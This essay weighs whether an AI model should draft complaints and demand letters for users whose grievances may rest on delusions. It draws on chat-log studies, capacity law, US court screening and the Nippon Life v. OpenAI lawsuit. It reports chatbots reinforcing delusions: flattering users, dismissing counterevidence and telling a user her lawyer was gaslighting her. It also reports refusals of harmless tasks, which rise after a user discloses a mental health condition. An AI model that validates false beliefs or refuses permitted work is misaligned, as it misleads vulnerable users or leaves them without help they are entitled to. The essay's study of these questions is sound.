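This matters for drafting because a demand letter selects facts that support the claim. An assistant working from the tenant's files could truthfully write that the landlord has keys and was in the building on the day the heating failed, that the neighbours' flats stayed warm, and that the police ignored two letters. Together, these facts look like a pattern. The tenant knows that a demand letter argues one side, so they are more like the user who was warned, but the warning reduced the risk without removing it.

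The model shows that this can happen but doesn't estimate how often. Its user hears only from the chatbot, whereas the tenant may also talk to an engineer, a sister or a doctor. Its user also weighs contrary evidence perfectly, which a person with a delusion by definition does not. The model is therefore better at explaining how a tentative suspicion becomes a firm belief than how an established delusion persists.

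### How a chatbot keeps a belief going

Moore and colleagues studied such conversations in the chat logs of 19 people. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and have since supplied material for DelusionEval, a test of chatbots. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. The chatbots restated what the user had just said in 36.3% of their messages, and gave the user or the ideas grand significance in 37.5%. Often they did both at once, rephrasing a remark, extending it and declaring it important. Drafting a claim normally involves rephrasing and extending what the user has said.

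The beliefs were mostly about conscious AI and scientific breakthroughs, though three of the 19 users felt that someone was watching them. In one conversation, the user brought articles and other people's accounts as counterevidence. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had found something others had worked hard to suppress. Two users felt they had to report their discoveries to authorities. One of them decided to notify space agencies about a way of seeing into the future, and the chatbot flattered the user for it. None of the 19 case summaries mentions a lawsuit or a formal complaint.

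Mehta and colleagues used the same people's logs to ask who was influencing whom. Their model predicts whether a speaker's next message will endorse a delusion:

log-odds = *α* + *β*₁*z*₁ + *β*₂*z*₂

Here *α* is the speaker's baseline, *z*₁ is the accumulated influence of the speaker's own earlier delusional messages, and *z*₂ is the accumulated influence of the other party's. Each delusional message adds to the relevant *z*, which then fades by a fixed proportion per turn. The *β*s set how strongly each influence counts. Because influence can build up faster than it fades, many messages with small effects can together have a large one.

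The users' influence on the chatbot was strong but brief, losing half its force in about half a turn. The chatbot's influence on the users was weaker and lasted nearly twice as long. The statistical model fit the data much worse when the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the users. The largest influence overall was the chatbot's on itself, which took two and a half turns to lose half its force. In about a quarter of the chatbot's messages, its own earlier statements had raised the odds of endorsing a delusion at least sevenfold. The users' own earlier statements had an effect that large in fewer than 3% of their messages.

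If this holds for drafting, the first version of the letter matters a lot. Once the assistant has written that the landlord released gas eleven times, that sentence is part of its earlier output, and every request to "make it stronger" builds on it. A draft may also be longer and more assertive than an ordinary reply. Applying the finding to drafts is an inference, because Mehta and colleagues didn't separate drafts from other messages.

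### Filing, losing and filing again

The assistant sees little of what happens after the tenant sends the letter. The landlord may reply through a lawyer, which gives the tenant a real hostile letter to add to the imagined hostile acts. The tenant may also have spent money, told friends and quarrelled with the neighbours, which makes it harder to admit a mistake. If the claim fails, the tenant may come to suspect more people, as Kraepelin's tailor did after his defeats.

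*Unusually persistent complainants* (Lester, Wilson and colleagues, 2004) is the best-known modern study of such people. Staff at six Australian ombudsmen's offices filled in questionnaires about complainants they considered unusually persistent and about matched controls. The offices take cases that others have failed to resolve, so even the controls had not given up easily. The persistent group stood out for pursuing vindication, which a repair or a refund may not provide. Lester and colleagues say they "lay waste to their own lives" while putting great demands and stress on the organisations they complain to.

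That description comes from the staff who dealt with them. Pal (2004) objected in a letter to the same journal, *In defence of complainants*, that the complaints had received no independent legal review, so readers could not know whether they had merit. This is a serious gap because, if some of the complaints were sound, bad handling could explain part of the persistence and part of the damage.

Dutch disciplinary cases suggest that persistent complainants are wrong more often than others, but not always. In *Complaints against health professionals regarding patients’ suicidal thoughts and behaviours*, tribunals upheld 10% of the complaints by people with two or more cases, against 24% of complaints overall. The first group had only ten people, and the figures don't measure delusion. *Threat management*, a 2021 paper on preventing violence, warns that persistence and a sense of injustice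 are not enough to call someone querulous, and that querulous behaviour does not automatically bring a risk of violence.

Lester and colleagues' comparison also doesn't show whether people become more convinced because they keep filing, or keep filing because they were convinced from the start. Clinicians have seen enough cases to know that conviction and repeated filing go together, but a questionnaire about finished or long-running disputes can't show which came first.

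Access to complaint systems may matter as well. Mullen and Lester (2006), in *Vexatious Litigants and Unusually Persistent Complainants and Petitioners*, note that psychiatrists lost interest in querulous paranoia over some forty years, just as complaint bodies multiplied and drew more people into pursuing grievances. An assistant could widen access again by making complaints much easier to write. The tailor had to compose every petition himself, and a tenant who had to do the same might stop after the second rejection. With an assistant, the tenant can draft an appeal in a minute. That appeal has to explain why the ombudsman got the case wrong, and the tenant already has collusion as an explanation.

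### How much of this the chatbot causes

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) is the widest collection of reported harm. It covers 185 accounts, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners and others who knew them. Clinically experienced raters found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 accounts. Of these, 58 involved grandiose beliefs and 35 persecutory ones, and in 50 the chatbot had validated what the person believed. Of all 185 accounts, 57% mentioned social isolation, 33% the breakdown of a relationship and 17% the loss of a job, and four accounts described a death by suicide.

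Morrin and colleagues say the reports can't establish prevalence or cause. Nobody verified the accounts, which came through a website form run by the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe chatbots have harmed them. Someone who used a chatbot through a delusional episode and came to no harm, or whom the chatbot persuaded to see a doctor, would have had little reason to fill in the form. Many of the 19 chat logs came through the same group, and both log studies used the same logs, so the three papers are much less independent than they look.

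In some cases the illness came first. A third of the reports mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, and 6% an earlier psychotic disorder. The true shares could be higher, because the form for relatives didn't ask about diagnosis. Reports mentioned a diagnosis for 55% of the users who wrote for themselves, but for only 9% of the people described by others. But the raters suspected a first episode of mental illness in 45% of the reports and a worsening of an existing one in only 11%. Even a first episode may have begun before the chats, or may have been going to happen without them. Earlier patients built delusions around radio and television, and few people would say those technologies caused the illness.

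Mehta and colleagues partly answer this by showing that delusional messages from the chatbot help predict later ones from the user, even after accounting for what the user had already said. Because the chatbot's messages came first, this is better evidence of causation than a simple correlation. But a third factor that the model doesn't measure, such as a bad night's sleep or a worsening illness, could drive both. The labels also describe what people typed, which may differ from how firmly they believed it.

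Simply telling the tenant that the belief is false may not help, since Mehta and colleagues point to clinical work suggesting that contradicting a delusion often doesn't. Their model includes only endorsements, so it can't be used to predict the effects of refusals or corrections. If the assistant refuses to draft the claim, it may avoid strengthening the belief but do nothing to weaken it.

Researchers have not compared people who had a claim written for them with similar people who only talked about the same grievance, so none of these studies isolates the effect of drafting. Morrin and colleagues recorded "administrative" use in 14 of the 185 reports. That category might include letters and forms, but even if all 14 reports involved them, so few unverified accounts could not settle how drafting affects belief.

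An experiment that deliberately fed people's delusions would be unethical, but researchers could recruit people with ordinary disputes, such as a withheld deposit, and randomly assign them to receive a one-sided demand letter, a neutral chronology or no document. A week later, they could ask how sure each person was that the other side had acted in bad faith. The results would not transfer directly to delusions, but the experiment would test whether turning a grievance into a formal claim makes people more certain of it.

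Drafting a claim could also weaken the belief behind it. To write a good complaint about gas, the assistant has to ask the tenant when the gas came, what it smelled like and who else noticed it. A tenant who is not yet sure may find that they have few answers.

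## What a person loses when help is refused

If the assistant refuses to write the tenant's complaint, it avoids reinforcing the belief about thought-reading. But the tenant may spend another month without heating, and the assistant has made a decision that arguably belonged to the tenant.

### The case for leaving the decision to the tenant

Adults are allowed to hold false beliefs and act on them. People contest wills they have no hope of overturning and write to ministers about plots that don't exist, without first having to prove that they are being reasonable. Petitioning the authorities to correct a wrong is also a right in itself. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects it, and Americans' right to represent themselves in court is even older, as The Decoder notes in *The AI justice gap solution*. If people could petition only with true complaints, someone would have to decide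 whether each complaint was true before it could be made.

An ombudsman's job is to decide whether a tenant's complaint is justified, and the assistant can't investigate as an ombudsman can. If the assistant refuses to help, it has in effect dismissed the complaint without an inquiry, and the tenant can't appeal. The couple whom eBay employees harassed needed someone with the power to investigate, and an assistant that found their story too strange to write down would have made it even harder for them to get that help.

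This argument has limits. The right to complain doesn't include a right to someone else's help, and a human letter-writer could turn the tenant away. How much a refusal matters depends on where else the tenant can go. The tenant is also freer to take risks with their own interests than with the landlord's. Since nobody screens a demand letter, the argument supports drafting one less strongly than drafting the complaint. It also supports helping the tenant say what they want to say, but not adding eleven occasions that the assistant made up.

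The argument also assumes that the tenant is able to choose, and a delusion may interfere with that.

### Whether the tenant can make this decision

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets the test for this in England and Wales. The charity Mind's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* explains that an assessor asks whether the person can understand the information relevant to a decision, remember it for long enough, weigh it up or use it, and communicate a choice by any means. The law presumes that an adult has capacity until someone shows otherwise, and the assessor considers one decision at a time. An unwise choice does not prove incapacity. Hartlepool Borough Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005 in practice learning materials for adult social workers* covers the duty to support a person's autonomy even when their choice seems unwise, and how to tell such a choice from an inability to understand or weigh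 information.

The tenant has at least two decisions to make: whether to complain about the heating and whether to accuse the police. For the first, the tenant needs to know roughly what an ombudsman can do and that the landlord will see the complaint. The belief about gas has little effect on the tenant's ability to understand these facts. For the second, the tenant has to weigh the chance that the caseworker will stop taking the photographs seriously. A tenant with a fixed delusion may understand that risk and still give it no weight, because they would take a rejection as proof that the ombudsman is part of the plot. The same person could therefore have capacity for the heating complaint and lack it for the accusation, even though both are in one document.

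Research on hospital patients supports judging a person's capacity separately for each decision. In *Unwell in hospital but not incapable*, researchers assessed 84 inpatients with schizophrenia or related psychoses. Only 31% could make decisions about their treatment, but 51% could decide whether to take part in research. The symptom most strongly associated with incapacity was lack of insight for treatment decisions and disordered thinking for research decisions. *Cross-sectional study on the dissociation of decision-making capacity for antipsychotic treatment* found that, among people with schizophrenia who had reduced capacity to consent to antipsychotics, about a third could still decide about a COVID-19 vaccine.

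Capacity also varies widely between patients. *The capacity of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder individuals to make autonomous decisions*, a review, describes a study of 112 people with psychotic disorders who had recently been admitted to hospital. More than half could make treatment decisions, including 90.5% of those admitted voluntarily. Patients with stronger psychotic symptoms tend to understand treatment information less well, but symptom strength explains only about a fifth of the variation, based on the correlation of −0.45 reported in *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients*.

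These studies concern medical decisions and research, so applying them to formal claims takes some guesswork. The decision to accuse the landlord of reading thoughts is about the content of the delusion, so lack of insight may impair it as it impairs decisions about antipsychotics. The decision to complain about the heating is probably more like the decision about the vaccine.

If many people who have been diagnosed and hospitalized can make such decisions, an assistant should not infer incapacity from a suspected delusion. It can ask what the tenant expects the ombudsman to do, and the answer may be informative, but it can't assess the tenant's capacity. A court that doubts a party's capacity can call for medical evidence and appoint someone to conduct the case. That is a reason to let a doubtful claim reach a court, but these safeguards don't protect a landlord who receives a demand letter.

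### What the disability convention requires

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities goes further than the English test, at least as its monitoring committee interprets it. Under article 12, people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, meaning that they can hold rights and exercise them, for example by making a contract or bringing a claim. In *General comment No. 1*, the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2014) distinguishes legal capacity from mental capacity, a person's skill at making decisions, and concludes that poor decision-making skills never justify taking legal capacity away.

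Many states take away people's legal capacity, some because of a diagnosis, some because a decision looks likely to end badly, and some because the person fails a functional test like the one in England. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects all three approaches. It objects that states apply functional tests to disabled people in a discriminatory way and presume they can accurately assess the inner workings of the human mind. The second objection applies even more strongly to an assistant that tries to make that assessment from a typed paragraph.

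In substituted decision-making, someone else decides according to what they think is in the person's best interests. The committee wants states to replace this with supported decision-making, in which a supporter may explain, advise and help the person communicate, but the person decides and keeps "the right to take risks and make mistakes". If serious efforts fail to establish what the person wants, the supporter should follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences.

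A 2018 correction greatly broadened the definition of a substituted decision-making system by changing an "and" to an "or". A system now counts if it removes legal capacity for even one decision, whether or not it has the other features on the committee's list. The committee still opposed such systems in 2025, when it called on North Korea to abolish guardianship and every form of substituted decision-making, according to a compilation by the International Disability Alliance (2025).

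Many states that have ratified the convention haven't gone that far. English law still lets others decide in the best interests of a person who lacks capacity. Its defenders can point to someone in acute psychosis who wants to hand over their savings to an imagined persecutor. Following that wish would defeat what the person wanted a month earlier and will probably want again. The committee answers, partly on historical grounds, that a power meant for rare emergencies can extend well beyond them, since states that denied people legal capacity have also taken away their right to vote, to marry and to refuse treatment.

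Article 13 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires states to ensure that people with disabilities have effective access to justice on an equal basis with others. This includes providing accommodations during investigations and other preliminary stages as well as at trial. Help with wording a complaint could be one such accommodation.

Neither article directly binds a company that makes an assistant, and a refusal does not remove anyone's legal capacity, since the tenant can still write the complaint alone. The committee does ask states to stop private parties from interfering with these rights, but declining to help is rarely interference. The distinction between supporting and substituting is still useful. An assistant supports the tenant's decision when it explains how a caseworker may react to the thought-reading claim and then lets the tenant choose, but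 it substitutes its own decision when it quietly drops the claim for the tenant's own good. The committee also wants safeguards against undue influence, including deception and manipulation, so its position does not justify a sycophantic assistant telling the tenant that the plot is real.

### Scarce help and real grievances

A refusal does little harm if the tenant can see a lawyer next week. But in the United States, low-income people get no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their civil legal problems, according to the Legal Services Corporation's *LSC Budget Request FY 2027*. The legal aid organisations that the corporation funds across the country turn away 49% of eligible applicants, or 1.8 million people a year. They fully represent only 29% of the people they help, and the rest get advice or brief services. To be eligible in 2026, a person living alone could earn at most $19,950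 a year, according to the corporation's announcement *LSC says $2 billion needed*.

The 92% comes from a survey that the corporation published in *The Justice Gap* (2022), seven months before ChatGPT was released, so it doesn't reflect help from AI. The corporation is also asking Congress for $2.1 billion, and its figure measures problems, not claims that a court would have upheld. But the need is hard to dismiss, since PSLS's *2022 Justice Gap Report* (2022), a legal aid group's digest of the survey, adds that 74% of low-income households had at least one civil legal problem in a year, and 20% had ten or more.

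People with psychosis are also more likely than most to have a real complaint. They are about four to six times as likely as the general population to become victims of crime, according to *Gender differences in characteristics of violent and sexual victimization*. Across the studies it cites, a median of 66% had suffered violence or threats in adulthood. In *Please tell me what happened*, a third of 353 Dutch patients with a psychotic disorder reported being a victim in the previous year. More than half of the crimes took place at home or somewhere else familiar, and the offender was someone the patient knew. Patients had told a health professional about roughly half of the crimes against the person, but their psychiatrists knew of only 16%. A psychiatrist can be unaware of a real assault on a patient, so an assistant should not treat a lack of outside confirmation as a sign that nothing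 happened.

Official records are less stark. In *A case-linkage study of crime victimisation in schizophrenia-spectrum disorders*, one patient in ten had a record as a victim of violent crime, a higher share than in the comparison group. But the patients were less likely to have a record of victimisation of any kind. Records include only crimes that someone reported and an official wrote down, so unrecorded crimes may explain some of the difference.

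A person with a serious mental illness may depend on a landlord, a benefits agency and at times a hospital, and may need to contest their decisions. Hospitals can hold some patients against their will, so many countries have tribunals to hear their appeals. Mach (2026), in *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada's courts*, describes a woman in British Columbia who used AI in a lawsuit claiming that her detention in a hospital was unlawful. The article mentions no diagnosis. An assistant that avoided any story involving police and a hospital would fail people in her position.

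### What AI help achieves

Some people have won without a lawyer by using AI. Lynn White, who had fallen behind on payments for a mobile home in California, lost an eviction case with a court-appointed lawyer. White appealed alone, with help from ChatGPT and Perplexity, and overturned the eviction, Marcus reports in The Independent. *Free Legal Advice From ChatGPT Actually Helped A Man Win* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a driver who used ChatGPT in a three-year dispute over a parking charge, which the operator eventually dropped. *Pro Se Advocacy in the AI Era* (Soliman, 2026) reports that a client at a San Francisco legal clinic used AI to summarise hundreds of pages, and a lawyer could then advise on next steps in under half an hour.

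Nobody knows how typical these cases are. Strom (2026) wrote in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* that "there is no database tracking how widespread that is." When Soliman surveyed self-represented litigants about using ChatGPT, only seven agreed to share their experience. Researchers keep databases of court rulings about fake AI citations, so failures are much better documented publicly than successes.

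People commonly use AI in legal disputes. Mach reports that by June 2026, 51.4% of respondents to a Canadian support group's intake survey had used AI to help represent themselves. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI writing in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases.

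Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, used features of the writing to flag US federal court complaints that people had probably drafted with AI, then compared their outcomes with those of other complaints. The flagged complaints came from first-time filers more often. They won no more often, and courts dismissed them more often. This doesn't show that AI made anyone's case worse, because people with weak cases may be more inclined to use it. For someone who would otherwise have filed nothing, the relevant comparison is with not filing. Court data also leave out disputes that a letter resolves before anyone files, such as when a landlord repairs a boiler a week after receiving a clear demand.

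Steven Hinkley, a judge in Alberta, told Mach that documents from self-represented people now look the way they should, but that their arguments are no better and the people themselves are harder to talk out of bad ones. A tenant with dated photographs and a sound complaint may need only the better form. In *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs*, Colbert writes from the defence side and complains at length about the cost of such filings, but accepts that help with drafting often determines whether a person is heard or dismissed outright.

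All of this evidence is about self-represented people in general, and none of it isolates those with delusions.

### What a refusal may do

Delay is the most concrete risk. Self-represented litigants face the same deadlines as lawyers, and a court may reject a sound claim because it came late. If the assistant turns down the whole request because of one sentence about thought-reading, the tenant also gets no help with the heating claim. The tenant may then write it alone, find an advice centre or give up. Any estimate of how many people would miss a deadline as a result is conjecture.

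A refusal might also reinforce the tenant's belief that they are being persecuted. They already think the landlord and the police are working together, and they could take an assistant's sudden refusal to discuss them as a sign that it is involved too. This too is conjecture, though it is consistent with how people fit bad news into unfalsifiable beliefs.

The nearest evidence comes from people who used chatbots for mental health support. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. Thirteen of the users had experienced a refusal. One had mentioned getting tired after a single drink, and the chatbot warned that it couldn't give medical advice. He no longer felt that its makers were on his side and wondered what they would do with the information. Another felt "kind of betrayed" when a chatbot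 would not help during an online conflict. A therapist thought a person who already felt hopeless might conclude that even the AI didn't want to help.

One man who was angry at first about being refused later decided that ChatGPT had been right to send him to get help, and added that he lived ten minutes from a hospital. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, participants rated the long-term effect of refusals at 4.07 on average, almost exactly neutral, and the short-term effect at 3.49. The sample was small and self-selected, the scenarios came mostly from online complaints, and the participants weren't asking for help with formal claims. The study shows that a refusal can feel like abandonment or surveillance, but it doesn't show how a refusal affects a delusion.

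One of the interviewees switched to Gemini after ChatGPT refused to help. A tenant could do the same, since systems differ a lot in what they refuse. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, gave several models the same harmless multi-step tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of them and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Refusing harmless tasks isn't evidence of care, so these figures don't show which system would handle a delusion better. They suggest that a determined user will find a system that will help, and that system may write "CONFIRMED" beside every suspicion.

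Yildirim also found that models can refuse more often when users disclose a mental health condition. When the request began with a bland description of the user's job and hobbies, Opus 4.5 refused 38.1% of the harmless tasks. Adding the sentence "I have a mental health condition" raised this to 46.0%. The bland description alone had made more difference than the disclosure. Across models, the effect of the disclosure was modest and not always statistically significant, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. But a tenant who mentions a past diagnosis to be honest could be refused help with the boiler because of it.

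In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, the assistant flagged 278, of which 80 rested on delusions and 198 did not. Refusing all 278 would be worthwhile only if the average harm prevented in the 80 were about two and a half times the average loss in the 198. Many of the people who made the 198 requests will have weak claims and lose little, which favours refusal. But some of the people with delusions will also have a real problem, such as a broken boiler, and they would lose that claim too.

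The calculation also assumes that everyone accepts the refusal. People with a consuming grievance may be more likely to try another tool than people with an ordinary one. Suppose half of the 80 do so, but a quarter of the 198. Refusal then prevents harm in 40 cases and causes a loss in about 149, so the harm prevented in each case would have to be nearly four times the loss for refusal to do more good than harm. Those shares are invented, but if people with delusions are more likely to persist, refusal will mostly stop people who don't have them.

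## What the law asks of people and companies that draft claims

If an assistant helps everyone who asks, some claims about thought-reading gas will end up in court. American judges have been separating such claims from sound ones for decades, and they may dismiss fewer of them at the start than an assistant would predict.

### How US courts screen delusional allegations

People who can't afford the filing fee in a US federal court can ask the court to waive it. Because they risk no money by filing, Congress lets judges dismiss their cases early if the claims are frivolous. In *Neitzke v. Williams* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that a complaint is frivolous only if it lacks an arguable basis in law or in fact. The case did not involve delusions; a prisoner with a brain tumour had complained that prison doctors refused to treat him.

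A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case at the outset must normally assume that the alleged facts are true. In fee-waived cases, the Court explained, judges also have the unusual power to look behind the allegations and dismiss claims that are "clearly baseless", such as those describing "fantastic or delusional scenarios".

Three years later, *Denton v. Hernandez* tested how far this power goes. A California prisoner alleged in five lawsuits that guards and inmates at several prisons had drugged and raped him a total of 28 times. He remembered almost none of it and had inferred it from needle marks and stains. A magistrate thought no single complaint was necessarily frivolous, but that the five together looked "wholly fanciful". The appeals court disagreed, mainly because no indisputable fact contradicted him.

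Justice O'Connor (1992), writing for the Supreme Court, ruled that judges don't need such a fact. They can dismiss allegations that are irrational or wholly incredible, but not those that are merely unlikely, and at this early stage they must lean towards the plaintiff. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether the prisoner's allegations could be dismissed on these grounds. Two other inmates had signed statements that they saw some of the assaults, and rape does happen in prisons.

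The tenant's claim that a gas reads thoughts would probably fail this test. In *Schottler v. State* (2010), a man alleged that someone had put a metal pin in his head and was "wringing out" his brain, and that officials ignored his pleas. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal. It could judge the allegations without anyone diagnosing the man. By contrast, the claims that the landlord poisons the tenant through the vents or lets himself in at night are only unlikely, so a judge should not dismiss them just from reading them.

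Courts use a standard close to that of the cautious assistant in the earlier example, which flagged only physically impossible claims and missed most of the delusional ones. Courts can let some through because a plaintiff must later produce evidence or lose, but an assistant has no later stage at which to correct a mistake.

Paying the filing fee changes the procedure. O'Connor noted that if a judge dismisses a fee-waived case as frivolous, the plaintiff can pay the fee and file the same allegations again. Munger, in a 1998 comment in the *Tulane Law Review*, describes a plaintiff who paid the fees and sued two presidents, IBM and NASA over an alleged global conspiracy, parts of which she said she had learned about by telepathy. IBM's lawyers had to appear in court before the judge dismissed the case for failing to state a valid claim. That dismissal is hard to reconcile with *Neitzke*, where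 the Court said that judges may not dismiss a case on that ground simply because they disbelieve the facts. Munger worried that vague standards could also lead judges to dismiss the occasional valid case that sounds delusional, though he thought the risk was small.

Since Congress widened the fee-waiver statute in 1996, judges must also dismiss fee-waived complaints that fail to state a valid legal claim. They still apply the test for incredible facts, as *Schottler* shows.

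*GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) explains that judges also read the filings of self-represented litigants generously, but hold those litigants to the same rules as lawyers. If the tenant's complaint is muddled, a judge should look for the heating claim in it, but a generous reading can't make the claim about thought-reading credible.

Combining the two claims could still get the tenant's heating claim dismissed. A dispute about a broken boiler normally belongs in state court. If the tenant brings it in federal court on the basis of the allegation against the police, and the judge dismisses that allegation early, the judge will usually dismiss the heating claim too. The tenant would then have to start again in state court.

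### What a person certifies by filing

Under *Rule 11*, as published by Justia, anyone who files a paper in a US federal court, with or without a lawyer, certifies four things about it after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances": it has no improper purpose, such as harassment; its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it; its factual claims have evidence behind them, or are marked as likely to have it after further investigation; and any denials of the other side's facts have a reasonable basis.

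The tenant could sincerely believe the thought-reading allegation and still break this rule by signing it, because the rule requires a reasonable inquiry as well as belief. Judges can consider a person's lack of legal training when deciding on a penalty. Before asking for a penalty, an opponent must give the filer 21 days to withdraw the paper.

Using an assistant doesn't shift any of this responsibility. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia's *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a notice to self-represented parties, warns that inaccurate facts or citations may lead to sanctions, including dismissal. In January 2026 the Seventh Circuit declined to punish a self-represented man whom it suspected of citing cases that an AI had made up, but it reminded such litigants that "accuracy and honesty matter". Pierga reports that a Missouri appeals court ordered another litigant to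 pay $10,000 over a frivolous appeal that cited invented cases. Both litigants got into trouble over fake legal authorities rather than unbelievable factual claims.

### When a person keeps filing

Courts can stop a persistent filer from starting new cases without permission. In California, for example, a judge can declare someone a vexatious litigant if they have lost at least five cases in seven years while representing themselves, not counting small claims. The judge can then bar them from filing another case without a lawyer unless a presiding judge agrees. Federal judges can make similar orders, but the appeals court for the western states requires them to give the person notice, set out the record of filings, find that the filings were frivolous or harassing, and keep the order narrow.

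Courts in England and Wales can make three kinds of civil restraint order. If a person makes two applications in one case that are "totally without merit", a judge can make a limited order, which requires them to get permission before making further applications in that case. If they persist, an extended order applies the same requirement to new claims connected with the dispute, and a general order applies it to claims on any subject.

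The English scheme is based on whether each application had any merit, whereas California's five-case test is based on the number of defeats. The number of defeats is a cruder measure of bad conduct, because a person can lose five arguable cases. Neither system requires a psychiatric finding, and both leave a way for someone to bring a sound claim after many bad ones. The orders bind the litigant, and an assistant would not normally know about one unless the user mentioned it.

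### What a lawyer could sign for the tenant

Suppose the tenant takes the photographs and the story about the gas to a lawyer. Most US states base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules. Rule 3.1 forbids a lawyer to bring a case, or argue a point in one, without a non-frivolous basis in law and fact. The lawyer doesn't have to prove the facts beforehand or even expect to win.

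The lawyer could sign a claim for five weeks without heating once the photographs and the tenancy agreement support it. The gas allegation needs more investigation. The lawyer could ask the tenant about heaters and headaches, urge them to have the air tested at once, and allege a leak if the test finds one.

No lawyer could properly sign the allegation that the landlord and the police read the tenant's thoughts. Attributed wording, which presents a statement as what the client saw, heard or believes, would not solve this in a court claim. "The tenant believes that the landlord reads their thoughts" is true, but the tenant can win damages only if the landlord actually reads them.

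The lawyer has more freedom outside court, since Rule 11 doesn't cover letters or complaints to an ombudsman. But Model Rule 4.1 still forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to anyone. The lawyer could write to the landlord to demand a fume test and a repair by a certain date, but could not assert that the gas reads thoughts. In a complaint to the ombudsman, the lawyer could truthfully report what the client believes, but would probably advise against doing so.

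Rule 1.14 applies when a client has a reduced ability to make considered decisions, for example because of mental illness. The lawyer must keep a normal relationship with the client as far as reasonably possible, so the tenant still decides whether to complain about the heating. The lawyer may take protective action only if the client is at risk of substantial harm and can't adequately look after their own interests. That could mean talking to relatives or, in serious cases, asking a court to appoint a guardian. A strange belief about the vents doesn't by itself justify either step.

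If the tenant insists on suing the police, the lawyer can refuse that part of the work or withdraw. The tenant can still file the claim alone, which until recently also meant writing it alone.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

A woman took her lawyer's advice to ChatGPT, and her legal opponent is now suing OpenAI over the filings that followed, which the opponent calls meritless. The case involves no finding of delusion, and the complaint attributes the filings to anger.

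Nippon Life (2026), the American subsidiary of a Japanese insurer, gives its version of events in that complaint. It insured the staff of a separate company, Nippon Express USA, where Graciela Dela Torre worked. In 2019 she claimed long-term disability benefits for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. Nippon Life approved the claim but stopped paying in November 2021, and she sued. In January 2024 she settled, accepting a payment and giving up all further claims over the benefits.

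A year later she told her lawyer that the settlement rested on errors and omissions. He replied that the case could not be reopened. Nippon alleges that she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT, asked whether he was gaslighting her, was told that he was, and then dismissed her lawyers. She asked the court to reopen the case in a motion that ChatGPT allegedly drafted, arguing among other things that her lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page. The judge refused in February 2025, finding that her "second thoughts" were not a valid reason to reopen it. By then she had sued two other companies, and in March she added Nippon to that lawsuit.

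The complaint lists 87 documents that she filed across the two cases, leaving out the original motion and the versions of the second lawsuit's complaint. In the first case, it lists 21 motions, one subpoena and eight notices and statements after the motion to reopen. In the second, it lists 44 motions, memoranda and similar papers, plus 14 requests for judicial notice, in which a party asks the court to accept a fact without proof. One of those requests is also among the 44. News reports give lower figures. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, puts the total at over 60, and National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) gives at least 44, which covers only part of the second case.

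In some of these papers she accused Nippon's in-house lawyer of forgery. After he was injured in an accident and the court gave Nippon more time, she asked the court to make him prove his injuries. Another paper cited a 2013 decision called *Carr v. Gateway*, which Nippon says exists only in her papers and in ChatGPT's "mind". Bayles (2026), in *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use*, found a real case of that name, but it was a consumer protection case that a different court decided in 2011.

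Nippon sued OpenAI, and not Dela Torre, on 4 March 2026. It relies on three legal theories:

- **Interference with a contract.** OpenAI allegedly knew about the settlement through the chats and intentionally induced her to break it.
- **Abuse of process.** She allegedly used court procedures to harass Nippon, and OpenAI helped her do it.
- **Unlicensed practice of law.** ChatGPT allegedly gave legal advice and drafted court papers in Illinois without a licence.

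Nippon wants $300,000 for its costs and $10 million in punitive damages. It also wants the court to bar OpenAI from helping Dela Torre with legal matters and from practising law in Illinois.

In May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* quotes the company's argument that ChatGPT "is not a person" and neither has nor uses legal knowledge or skill. OpenAI argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that it was up to the judge in her own cases to decide whether her arguments were appropriate. It also said that ChatGPT can't have the knowledge or intent that the first two theories require.

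Nippon replied that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the model and is responsible for its product. It also cited OpenAI's account of AI agents hacking another company, which described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal. Kalish thinks OpenAI is inconsistent when it praises ChatGPT's help with legal work but calls it a mere predictor of words. The two positions are compatible, since a tool can be useful without intending anything. But OpenAI's argument about intent doesn't address the complaint that ChatGPT is badly designed.

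Nippon's interference theory looks difficult to prove. According to Nippon, Dela Torre told her lawyer that she wanted to challenge the settlement before she first asked ChatGPT about it. Nippon will therefore find it hard to show that ChatGPT gave her the idea, though ChatGPT may have made her more determined and her plan easier to carry out.

The licensing theory depends less on anyone's intentions. Kalish argues that an unlicensed friend who gave the same help would plainly have broken Illinois law. But Nippon chose a statute written for unlicensed individuals and left out the one Kalish considers a more obvious fit, a 1917 act that bans corporations from providing legal services.

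The case was pending when Kalish wrote on 9 October 2026, and the judge does not seem to have ruled on OpenAI's motion since. Even if the judge denies the motion, Nippon will still have to prove its account of the chats.

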